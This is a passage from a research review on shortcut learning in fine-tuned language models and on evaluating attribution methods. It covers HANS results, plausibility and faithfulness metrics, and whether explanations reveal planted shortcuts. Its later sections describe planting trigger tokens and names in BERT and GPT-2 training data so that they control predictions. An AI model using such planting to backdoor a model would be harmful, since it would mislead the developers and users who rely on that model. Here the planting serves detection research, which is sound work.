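Later experiments have reproduced BERT's behaviour on HANS. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained it on MNLI and found that it answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, for an accuracy of 52%. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5% accuracy for BERT on the lexical-overlap pairs that break the rule, with a standard deviation of about ten points between runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* also found that models with similar MNLI scores can differ greatly on HANS, so a single run is weak evidence about any training method.

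Larger models do better after fine-tuning but still have the problem. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples. Both scored 92% to 93% on MNLI with two labels, and at least 99% on the HANS pairs that follow the overlap rules. On the pairs that break the rules, Llama scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%, which is well above BERT's scores but below the 50% expected from random guessing.

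Gao, Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the models with written instructions during training. They computed the loss on each example with no added text, with a correct rule (use the full meaning, and don't answer "entailment" merely because words match), and with a wrong rule that recommends relying on overlap. Training lowered the first two losses and raised the third, which had a tenth of the second's weight. A model trained this way needs no added text at test time. Accuracy on the rule-breaking pairs rose to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen, while accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. Training with only the correct rule in the prompt gave 42.3% and 43.4%. The method requires someone to know about the spurious feature beforehand, and here the written rules described exactly what HANS tests.

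Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent repeat of the 2021 experiment in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned two model families, OPT and OLMo2, on 32, 64 or 128 examples, using prompts and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the pretrained ones fixed. They removed neutral pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on every test. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs on MNLI.

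| Training examples | OLMo2 32B: MNLI | HANS | PAWS | OPT 30B: MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.6% | 55.0% | 58.8% | 68.2% | 52.3% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 82.5% | 60.4% | 64.2% | 82.9% | 57.5% | 48.7% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 61.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 59.3% | 48.6% |

For the larger models, HANS accuracy rose with more data, whereas for RoBERTa it had fallen. The larger models may still have relied on overlap, because a model that got every pair that follows the overlap rule right and only 23% of the others would also score 61.5%. Boglioni and colleagues do not report the two halves separately. They also do not give scores from before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the models lost an ability they had at the start.

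OPT's results also show the danger of relying on one challenge set. As training data grew, OPT's HANS score rose by seven points while its PAWS score fell by four. Across all the models and tests, Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent relation between progress on one challenge set and progress on another after they accounted for accuracy on the training task. A model may learn to handle the sentence structures in HANS and still fail on examples where word overlap is misleading in some other way.

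Models that follow instructions without fine-tuning seem less affected. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI with only a prompt. No one fine-tuned the same model for comparison, so its size and general training could explain the difference.

Evidence on 2026 models is indirect. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) wrote new inference pairs that no model could have seen, including 148 whose hypotheses lack the best-known cues. Eight models, among them Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, got 93% to 98% of these 148 right when prompted. So current models can draw such inferences without those cues. But the instructions for writing the pairs targeted cues such as negation, and a pair with none of those cues can still have word overlap that matches its label.

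Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed every noun from MNLI pairs, which makes many of them hard or impossible for people to judge. The seven models that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage over guessing. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool earlier models, they kept only 14% to 29%. For several models, cues in the hypothesis alone did not explain their high accuracy on the MNLI pairs without nouns, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest word overlap as a possible reason. They did not test this explanation, but it could be tested with HANS or a similar dataset.

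## How explanation quality changes with the number of training examples

In Chen and colleagues' token lists from film reviews, words like "bad" and "great" replaced frequent tokens as the number of training examples rose from nine to 99. Either the model had begun to use better evidence, or the explanations had begun to show more accurately what evidence it used. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared explanations at six training sizes with words that people had marked as relevant. With very few examples, explanations from prompt-based models were closer to the human marks than those from models with a classification head, but the difference was no longer significant with plenty of data.

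### Data, models and attribution methods

The first dataset, Tweet Sentiment Extraction, consists of positive and negative tweets. Zhou and colleagues left out neutral tweets because annotators had mostly marked the whole text of those. The second, e-SNLI, adds human marks to SNLI's caption pairs. The training sets had 8, 32, 128, 512, 2,048 or 11,828 tweets, and 8, 32, 128, 1,024, 16,384 or 549,367 caption pairs.

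They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and the large RoBERTa, each with a classification head and with three kinds of prompting. The first kind used a hand-written template and updated all the weights. The second used the same template but updated only the bias terms, the constants each layer adds to its results. The third used an automatic search for a template and label words. For tweets, the search produced the label words "ragged" and "soldiers".

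They then used last-layer attention weights, integrated gradients and sampling Shapley to score the words in each test tweet or sentence pair, but not the words of the template.

### Average precision against human marks

Zhou and colleagues measured plausibility by average precision, which rewards an explanation for ranking the marked words near the top. If people marked *m* words, and *r*ⱼ is the rank at which the *j*-th of them appears, then

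$$AP = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{j}{r_j}$$

In the example tweet "the new album is really great", the marked words are "really" and "great". An explanation that ranks "great" first, "album" second and "really" third scores (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. One that begins with "the", "is", "great", "album" and "really", in that order, scores (1/3 + 2/5) / 2, or 0.37. Because the tweet is short and a third of its words are marked, even the worst possible ranking scores 0.27, and a random one averages 0.53.

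Average precision means little without a random baseline. Zhou and colleagues report baselines of 0.436 for tweets and 0.476 for e-SNLI, so an explanation that scores 0.50 on e-SNLI is barely better than ranking the words at random.

### The area under the masking curve

To measure faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded the model's performance at each step. If the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model needs, performance falls early and the area under the curve is small. Unlike AOPC, which tracks the probability of one predicted label, this curve tracks performance over the whole test set, and lower scores are better.

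Zhou and colleagues divided the area by the highest possible performance times the number of steps to compare models. The resulting scores are still not fully comparable, as an invented example shows. Two classifiers for a balanced two-label task start at 90% and 60% accuracy, and both end at 50% when every token is masked. With a good explanation, accuracy drops to 50% at the first step, and with a poor one it declines evenly to the end. "Highest possible performance" could mean 100% or the model's own unmasked accuracy, so the table gives both.

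| Unmasked accuracy | Explanation | Divided by 100% | Divided by own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | good | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 90% | poor | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 60% | good | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 60% | poor | 0.55 | 0.92 |

For each classifier, the good explanation scores better than the poor one under both definitions, but comparisons between classifiers depend on the definition. In the first column, the weak classifier's poor explanation scores almost as well as the strong classifier's good one. In the second, even the weak classifier's good explanation scores worse than the strong classifier's poor one.

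Zhou and colleagues report the gap between each explanation's score and the score from masking the human-marked words first. This removes some of the difference between models, but a weak model has little accuracy to lose, so its gap will tend to be small whatever the explanation.

### Prompting and plausibility

With the two smallest training sets, 8 and 32 examples, Zhou and colleagues found significant differences in plausibility in favour of prompting (*H* = 73.86 for tweets and 29.24 for e-SNLI, both *p* < 0.001). They used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. As the training sets grew, models with a classification head matched and then slightly exceeded prompted models, but the differences at the two largest sizes were not significant.

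A large *H* shows that the groups differ in rank but doesn't measure the size of the gap in plausibility. It also may not isolate the effect of prompting. Zhou and colleagues report the results as *H*(89), where 89 is presumably the number of scores minus one, since neither result would be significant with 89 degrees of freedom. Two groups among 90 scores cannot produce an *H* much above 67, so the test on tweets probably compared several groups at once. However, Zhou and colleagues say that all the comparisons at the small sizes were significant.

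Sampling Shapley's explanations were significantly more plausible than those of the other two methods on both tasks. In the 20 examples checked per dataset for each method, integrated gradients tended to give function words negative scores, while attention often concentrated its weight on a single token, which may have stored information about the whole sentence.

### Two readings of low plausibility

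A low score can occur because the model relies on irrelevant words or because the explanation misrepresents a sound model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that prompt-based models learn the task faster, which would attribute low scores to the model.

Wrong predictions complicate both. Zhou and colleagues explained the label that the model predicted, because nobody knows the true label when a classifier is in use, but the words that people marked justify the true label. Suppose a model correctly treats "great" as evidence for the positive label but predicts negative for some other reason. "Great" counts against that prediction, so a method with signed scores ranks it near the bottom, and average precision falls even though the explanation is right and the model used the word correctly. Classifiers trained on eight examples make many such errors. Gao, Fisch and Chen had found prompting more accurate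 than a new classification head at 16 examples per label, so its higher accuracy may explain some of its lead in plausibility.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, avoided this problem by explaining the true label when they compared explanations with the words people had marked. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples from e-SNLI and 5,000 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For Llama-2 on e-SNLI, the F1 agreement between gradient times input and the human marks rose from 35 to 46, compared with 27 for random words. Mistral's rose only from 40 to 43. On FEVER, agreement correlated with accuracy over ten passes through the data, with coefficients between 0.70 and 0.97.

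So plausibility can rise with accuracy even when wrong predictions don't affect the score. But Fayyaz and colleagues varied the amount of training, not the number of examples. They also point out that fine-tuning may both direct a model to the right words and make its workings easier to detect with gradients. Either effect, or both, could explain the rise in plausibility.

### What the masking results settle

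At the smallest training sizes, explanations of classification-head models may have been less plausible because the models responded to words that people would not choose, or because the explanations misrepresented models that used good evidence. Faithfulness, tested by masking the words an explanation ranks highest, should help distinguish these readings, since misleading explanations should score poorly. Zhou and colleagues found that sampling Shapley explanations were more faithful for classification-head models than for prompt-based models at every training size. Taken at face value, this supports the first reading.

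I would not lean on that conclusion.

 

Comparing explanation quality across different numbers of training examples means comparing different models, which Edin and colleagues advise against without rescaling the scores, even when the models differ only in their random seed. The finding that Shapley was more faithful than attention and integrated gradients is more reliable, because it also holds when the methods are compared within one model.

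Another result is evidence against the first reading. Masking words in Shapley's order hurt performance about as much as masking the human-marked words, and the difference was not significant. If a model ignored the marked words, masking them should have hurt it much less. But this result pools the training sizes, so a model trained on eight examples could still have ignored them.

The masking test can also fail completely on a poorly trained model. Before fine-tuning, Mistral and Llama-2 performed close to chance on e-SNLI, and Llama-2 answered "entailment" for over 80% of the pairs. When Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the input, neither model changed any predictions, so no explanation could have passed the test. After fine-tuning, masking every word changed 69% of Mistral's predictions and 57% of Llama-2's.

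More training does not always raise the faithfulness score, however. Fayyaz and colleagues tested Mistral on sorting medical biographies by occupation, a task on which the models were already accurate. When they masked the words with the largest gradients, 30% of predictions changed before fine-tuning and 16% changed after. They suggest that the model had learned more cues and could rely on the remaining words, so the faithfulness score can fall even when the classifier improves.

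A good explanation score also does not show that a classifier is sound. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) replaced the trained head of a BERT sentiment classifier with random weights. Masking words in the order given by a Shapley-based method still changed the prediction after about half as many words as masking at random. The explanation had identified words that affected the output, even though the random weights had made that output meaningless.

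Another weakness of masking is that the test is valid only if the model was trained on masked inputs, a condition that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states formally. BERT was trained this way, but with at most 15% of the tokens masked, and most points on the curve involve masking far more.

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) avoided masking by giving multilingual models the same inference pair in two languages and correlating the scores of matching words. Gradient times input, with the length of the vector as the score, reached a correlation of 0.72, while sampling Shapley reached only 0.23. Shapley's advantage therefore depends on the measure. This result does not overturn its lead, though, because high scores on this test seem to reflect consistency more than faithfulness. A method that records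 how strongly a layer responds to each word, without reference to the prediction, reached 0.70.

### Variation between random seeds

An explanation of one fine-tuned model may not hold for another trained on the same data. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the head's starting weights and agreed on most predictions. They measured the overlap between each pair's explanations by taking the top quarter of tokens from each and dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. For the Shapley-based method, the overlap averaged 65% over 16 combinations of model and dataset, or about eight shared tokens out of ten. For plain gradients it averaged 68%, but the overlap between a trained model and one with an untrained head was 69%, so the gradients barely reflected what the head had learned. The Shapley-based method's overlap in that second comparison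 was 29%.

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned a French relative of RoBERTa 200 times on the same 8,000 press articles to separate news from opinion. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. Among models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy, explanations correlated at only 0.12 to 0.18 for one text and 0.34 to 0.47 for another. For one news article, the explanations from two seeds highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation from a third highlighted political actors such as parties and the government. A researcher who had trained only one of these models could have reported either that the classifier relied on stop words or that it was sensible.

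Some of this variation comes from the attribution method. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), one method gave more uniform explanations across ten BERT seeds than gradient methods did. The variation also depends on the task. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) used sentences whose label depended only on whether they contained "John" or "James", and explanations were almost identical across 100 models. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the average correlation with the mean explanation fell to about 0.7 for that class. An attribution map can't highlight a missing word, so a sentiment classifier that predicts "negative" whenever it detects no praise would have the same problem, and its negative explanations might look like arbitrary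 lists of common tokens.

Small training sets probably make explanations less stable, but the direct evidence comes from tabular data, not text. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of simple model on subsets of five datasets, starting at 16 examples. Shapley-based explanations varied widely below 128 examples and converged as the data grew. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the randomness of training from that of the explanation method. On smaller datasets, changing the model's seed generally caused more disagreement than the explainer's sampling did, while on larger ones the sampling caused more.

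In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found that, on tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced agreement between explanations more than changing the order of examples or the pattern of dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Prompt-based fine-tuning has no new head to initialise, so its explanations might vary less between seeds. No one seems to have tested this on language models with 8 or 32 training examples.

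### Larger models

Zhou and colleagues also compared the large RoBERTa with Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA. They tuned RoBERTa's bias terms on eight examples and gave Vicuna eight in its prompt, without fine-tuning. Each score covers 100 test items. The faithfulness figures measure the gap from the human marks, so lower is better.

| Dataset and model | Plausibility: attention | Integrated gradients | Shapley | Faithfulness: attention | Integrated gradients | Shapley |
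|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tweets, Vicuna | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| e-SNLI, RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| e-SNLI, Vicuna | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With eight examples, Shapley did best on every measure for Vicuna but on none for RoBERTa, so its overall advantage does not hold for every model. Many of the differences are also small for a sample of 100. On e-SNLI, RoBERTa's explanations scored only 0.02 to 0.05 above the random baseline, and Vicuna's attention explanations scored below it.

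*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) still uses masking curves to rank methods for newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. A softer version of the test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this version flawed because methods that assign higher scores keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and gradient methods about 20, and the test rated the random scores as more faithful.

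Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share of words. With this correction, no method was clearly best at finding words sufficient for the prediction, and most beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. In a test that removed the highest-scoring words from short film-review excerpts, random scores did better than all eight attribution methods for one of the two main models. Huang and Chan did not include sampling Shapley, and they prompted the models without fine-tuning them, so the results at small training sizes still come mainly from BERT and RoBERTa.

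## Whether attribution methods find planted shortcuts

Masking tests and human annotations check an explanation only indirectly, because nobody knows which words a fine-tuned model really uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut, which is one or two tokens that determine the label regardless of the rest of the text. If the model learns to follow those tokens, a faithful explanation must rank them first. In 2021, Bastings and colleagues found that one of the simplest attribution methods passed this test almost perfectly on BERT, while the more elaborate integrated gradients often failed it. They knew which tokens to look for, but later experiments, mostly on images, tested whether explanations help people who don't know the shortcut in advance. These experiments also measured how often explanations highlight a feature that the model ignores.

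### How the test works

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets with two labels each: SST-2 film-review excerpts of about 20 tokens, IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. To make a synthetic example, they drew a text at random, inserted planted tokens at random positions and labelled it by a rule based on those tokens. These examples made each training set 20% larger. The planted tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", were new to the vocabulary, so no real text could contradict the rule.

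They tested three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a further special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first fixes the label.

Film ratings show why the more complex shortcuts matter, since the "3" in "3 out of 10" indicates the sentiment only together with the words after it. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens from the two-token shortcuts into some of the original texts without changing the labels, to reduce the risk that the models would treat synthetic examples differently from ordinary ones.

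Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. On test sets in which every text had planted tokens, BERT's accuracy was never below 99.7%. A second BERT, trained only on the original data, scored 50% on the same sets, so the rest of the text did not help predict the labels, and the first model must have relied on the planted tokens. Learning a shortcut lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data by at most 0.6 points on average, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would probably not have noticed the shortcut.

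The main measure is precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut. It gives the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that are planted ones, averaged over the test set *D*:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

A text with an ordered pair scores 1/2 if its two highest-scoring tokens are "#1" and "dull". With one planted token, a random ranking would score about 0.05 on average for a 20-token excerpt and about 0.005 for an IMDB review.

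### Results for BERT and an older network

The table shows precision for the main methods on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. "One", "context" and "pair" are the three kinds of shortcut.

| Model and method | SST-2: one | context | pair | IMDB: one | context | pair | Toxicity: one | context | pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
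| BERT, gradient mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (mask baseline) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (padding baseline) | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
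| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

For BERT, the gradient norm scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings. Its lowest score, 0.87, was on the long IMDB reviews. LIME did about as well on single tokens but clearly worse on combinations.

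Integrated gradients did far worse in almost every setting, and its scores depended heavily on the baseline. For a single token in an IMDB review, precision was 0.99 when a mask token stood for missing information and 0.28 when a padding token did. With a baseline of zeros, its precision matched that of gradient times input in all nine settings, despite the extra computation. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped.

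Whether a gradient method finds a planted token also depends heavily on how it reduces each token's gradient to a single score. Suppose a planted token's gradient has the four entries 3, −3, 2 and −2, and an ordinary word's entries are all 0.5. The planted token's gradient has a length of 5.1, compared with 1 for the ordinary word. But the planted token's entries cancel and average 0, while the ordinary word's average 0.5. A method that takes the mean therefore ranks the ordinary word higher, although the output is much more sensitive to the planted token.

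For the LSTM, the ranking of methods is almost reversed. Gradient norm found single-token shortcuts in the film reviews, but when the shortcut was a combination of two tokens, it usually found only one, for a precision of about 0.5. In the toxicity data, a reader would have to look through the 26 top-ranked tokens on average to find both tokens of the context shortcut, compared with 2 for BERT, the best possible result. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry each layer's input past that layer unchanged. They did not test this explanation, but the results show that the best method for BERT is not necessarily the best for another architecture.

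All these results come from a single run of each model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The gradient norm's success on BERT is still fairly solid, since no other method in the table beat it by more than 0.01 on any of nine separately trained models. The test leaves out sampling Shapley, which Chen and colleagues used for their token lists, so it gives no evidence for or against that choice. The planted shortcuts were also extreme, since they were never wrong and about one training example in six contained one. A few-shot classifier may rely on a stop word much more weakly.

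### Why another test found only 12%

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, reported a much worse result for BERT. In 30% of SST-2's training examples, they added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones. Gradients gave the planted word the highest score in only 12.1% of cases, and integrated gradients did so in only 13.5%.

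Bastings and colleagues blame the configuration used by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged the entries of each gradient. They did this to get a signed score, which the gradient norm cannot provide.

This is probably a large part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. When Bastings and colleagues averaged gradients themselves, they got 41% for single tokens on the same dataset, still more than three times 12.1%.

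Another difference between the experiments could explain some of the remaining difference in results. "Dragon" always agreed with the true sentiment of the review, so BERT could classify these examples correctly from words like "superb" without relying as much on the planted word. In the test by Bastings and colleagues, the label was unrelated to the review, and only the planted tokens could predict it. If BERT relied on "superb" as well as "dragon", an explanation that ranked "superb" first may have been correct. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report checking how much BERT relied on the planted words, so their figure does not separate failures of the attribution method from cases in which BERT relied little on the planted word.

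Their own method did better. It finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or that most resemble the test example, and then looks for the words that set them apart. The best version found the planted word 99% of the time, though others found it in as few as 30% of cases. An advantage of this approach is that it can point to a word that isn't in the test example.

The simpler methods also did better on a naturally occurring spurious feature. Some IMDB reviews include a numerical rating, and BERT learns to use it. In 100 test reviews with ratings, gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scoring tokens 64% of the time, and integrated gradients did so 78% of the time.

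### When the user does not know what to look for

A developer who suspects "#0" can check where an attribution method ranks it, but developers usually don't know which feature is spurious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with image classifiers that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds. In each dataset, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or a pair of stripes, or by blurring the background.

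To test whether a model relied on such a signal, they defined a spurious score, the probability that adding the signal to an image makes the model predict the associated class when it had predicted another class before. If a model classifies 100 X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty", and pasting in the tag changes 90 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.90. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

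They then compared attribution maps from spurious and normal models using a standard index of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The comparisons cover three situations:

- Known signal: how closely a spurious model's map matches the true location of the signal, for images that contain it. Higher is better.
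- Unknown signal: how closely the spurious model's maps resemble a normal model's, for images without the signal. If they look alike, they give the user no warning.
- False alarm: how closely a normal model's maps resemble a spurious model's, for images with the signal. A variant compares the normal model's maps with the location of the signal, which that model does not use. Higher values mean more false alarms.

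These results are for bone age. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Measure | Tag: gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop. | Blur: gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
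| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against the signal's location | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 | – | – | – |

When the user knows about the tag, the maps do point to it. They largely fail to reveal the blur, which has no sharp outline to highlight. For visible signals, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with it.

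The most troubling result is that a highlighted tag was no evidence that the model used it. Normal models barely used the tag, yet their maps matched its location nearly as well as those of models that depended on it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient maps of normal models matched the tag's location better (0.76) than those of spurious models (0.71).

The figures for unknown signals are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the two models' maps did differ. But a user with only one model can't see that difference, and two normal models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much. Interpreting the 0.37 requires the similarity between two such normal models as a baseline.

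Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
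|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The attribution maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Concept scores measure how sensitive a prediction is to a concept defined beforehand with example images. Only people who had both the concept scores and the warning tended to reject the spurious model.

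Attribution maps still helped somewhat. When people had no warning, the maps lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, and left the normal model's at 4. People seem to have become less sure about the spurious model without finding enough reason to reject it. Influential training images also lowered the spurious model's rating to 3, but the normal model got the same rating, so the images may just have made people more cautious.

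In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' small study on text, nine graduate students looked for words planted in IMDB reviews. The students knew that the problem was a correlation between single words and sentiment, and they could test new inputs on the model. Even so, they identified only 31.6% of the planted words with integrated gradients, 47.0% with the combined method, and 3.7% when they saw only the influential training reviews.

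### Information that people cannot see

Explanations may contain signs of an unknown spurious feature that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it is spurious or normal. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

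The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from each kind of model, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{JS},$$

where *D*_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, which leaves the classifier guessing at a cost of one bit per explanation, and 1 when they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because real classifiers rarely come close enough to this limit for the loss to be a good estimate.

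For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole image), the experiment used 100 spurious and 100 normal models trained to recognise simple shapes. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with integrated gradients on two image datasets. "Unaffected images" do not contain the signal and belong to classes that never had it in training.

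| Signal | dSprites: all images | Unaffected images | 3dshapes: all images | Unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always identify a spurious model, even from the explanation map of an image unrelated to the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would let a person identify one.

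The result contradicts the claim that explanations contain no information about unknown signals, but it offers little practical help. The classifier learned from 140 models whose status was known, half of which had the signal it was supposed to detect, and a developer with one suspicious model has no such set of models to train on.

It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Cardozo and colleagues simulated an ideal attribution map, which highlights the stripe if the model uses it and the shape otherwise. On unaffected images, the ideal maps are the same for both kinds of model, and a classifier given them scored 0.49. Real maps gave scores of up to 1.00, so those from the two kinds of model must differ in some other way. Training on altered images may leave general traces in a network that do not necessarily show which feature it relies on.

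Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In the Cardozo team's simulation, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the ideal map's 1.000. This criticism may not apply to the original results, though. Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity below 0.001 between two images of random noise, so the two teams must have calculated or scaled the index differently.

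### Planted names and triggers in decoder models

Unlike BERT, most current language models are decoders, in which each position receives information only from earlier ones. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in GPT-2, a small decoder. They trained it on almost 25,000 excerpts from IMDB reviews, after editing the actors' names in about 0.3% of them so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

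This was enough to change many predictions. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor inserted, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review that contained the wrong actor. A spurious feature can therefore be far rarer than the tokens in the BERT experiment and still dominate predictions.

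Eshuijs and colleagues ran each attribution method twice on 1,000 positive reviews, once with the planted name and once with a random name of the same length and gender. They then measured how well the scores separated the planted names from the random ones. This test is stricter than checking whether the planted name ranks high, because a method that gives every name a high score will fail it. LIME did better than integrated gradients. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test the gradient norm, so it is unknown whether its success on BERT extends to this model.

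The researchers' own method first finds the attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that push the prediction most strongly towards a label. It then scores each token by multiplying the attention the token receives by the label information at its position. The method matched LIME on one measure of separation and beat it on another, using one pass through the model instead of LIME's 3,000.

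Its scores, like those for BERT on film reviews, can be high for a full stop only because the model has collected evidence from earlier words there.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives similar reasons for caution with decoder models. It compares attribution scores for a model's internal features with the effects of changing those features. The attribution methods agreed well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects. When two methods highlight the same word, their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that either is correct. The methods could locate sentiment that researchers had inserted into a text (0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance) but not sentiment they had deleted (0.52).

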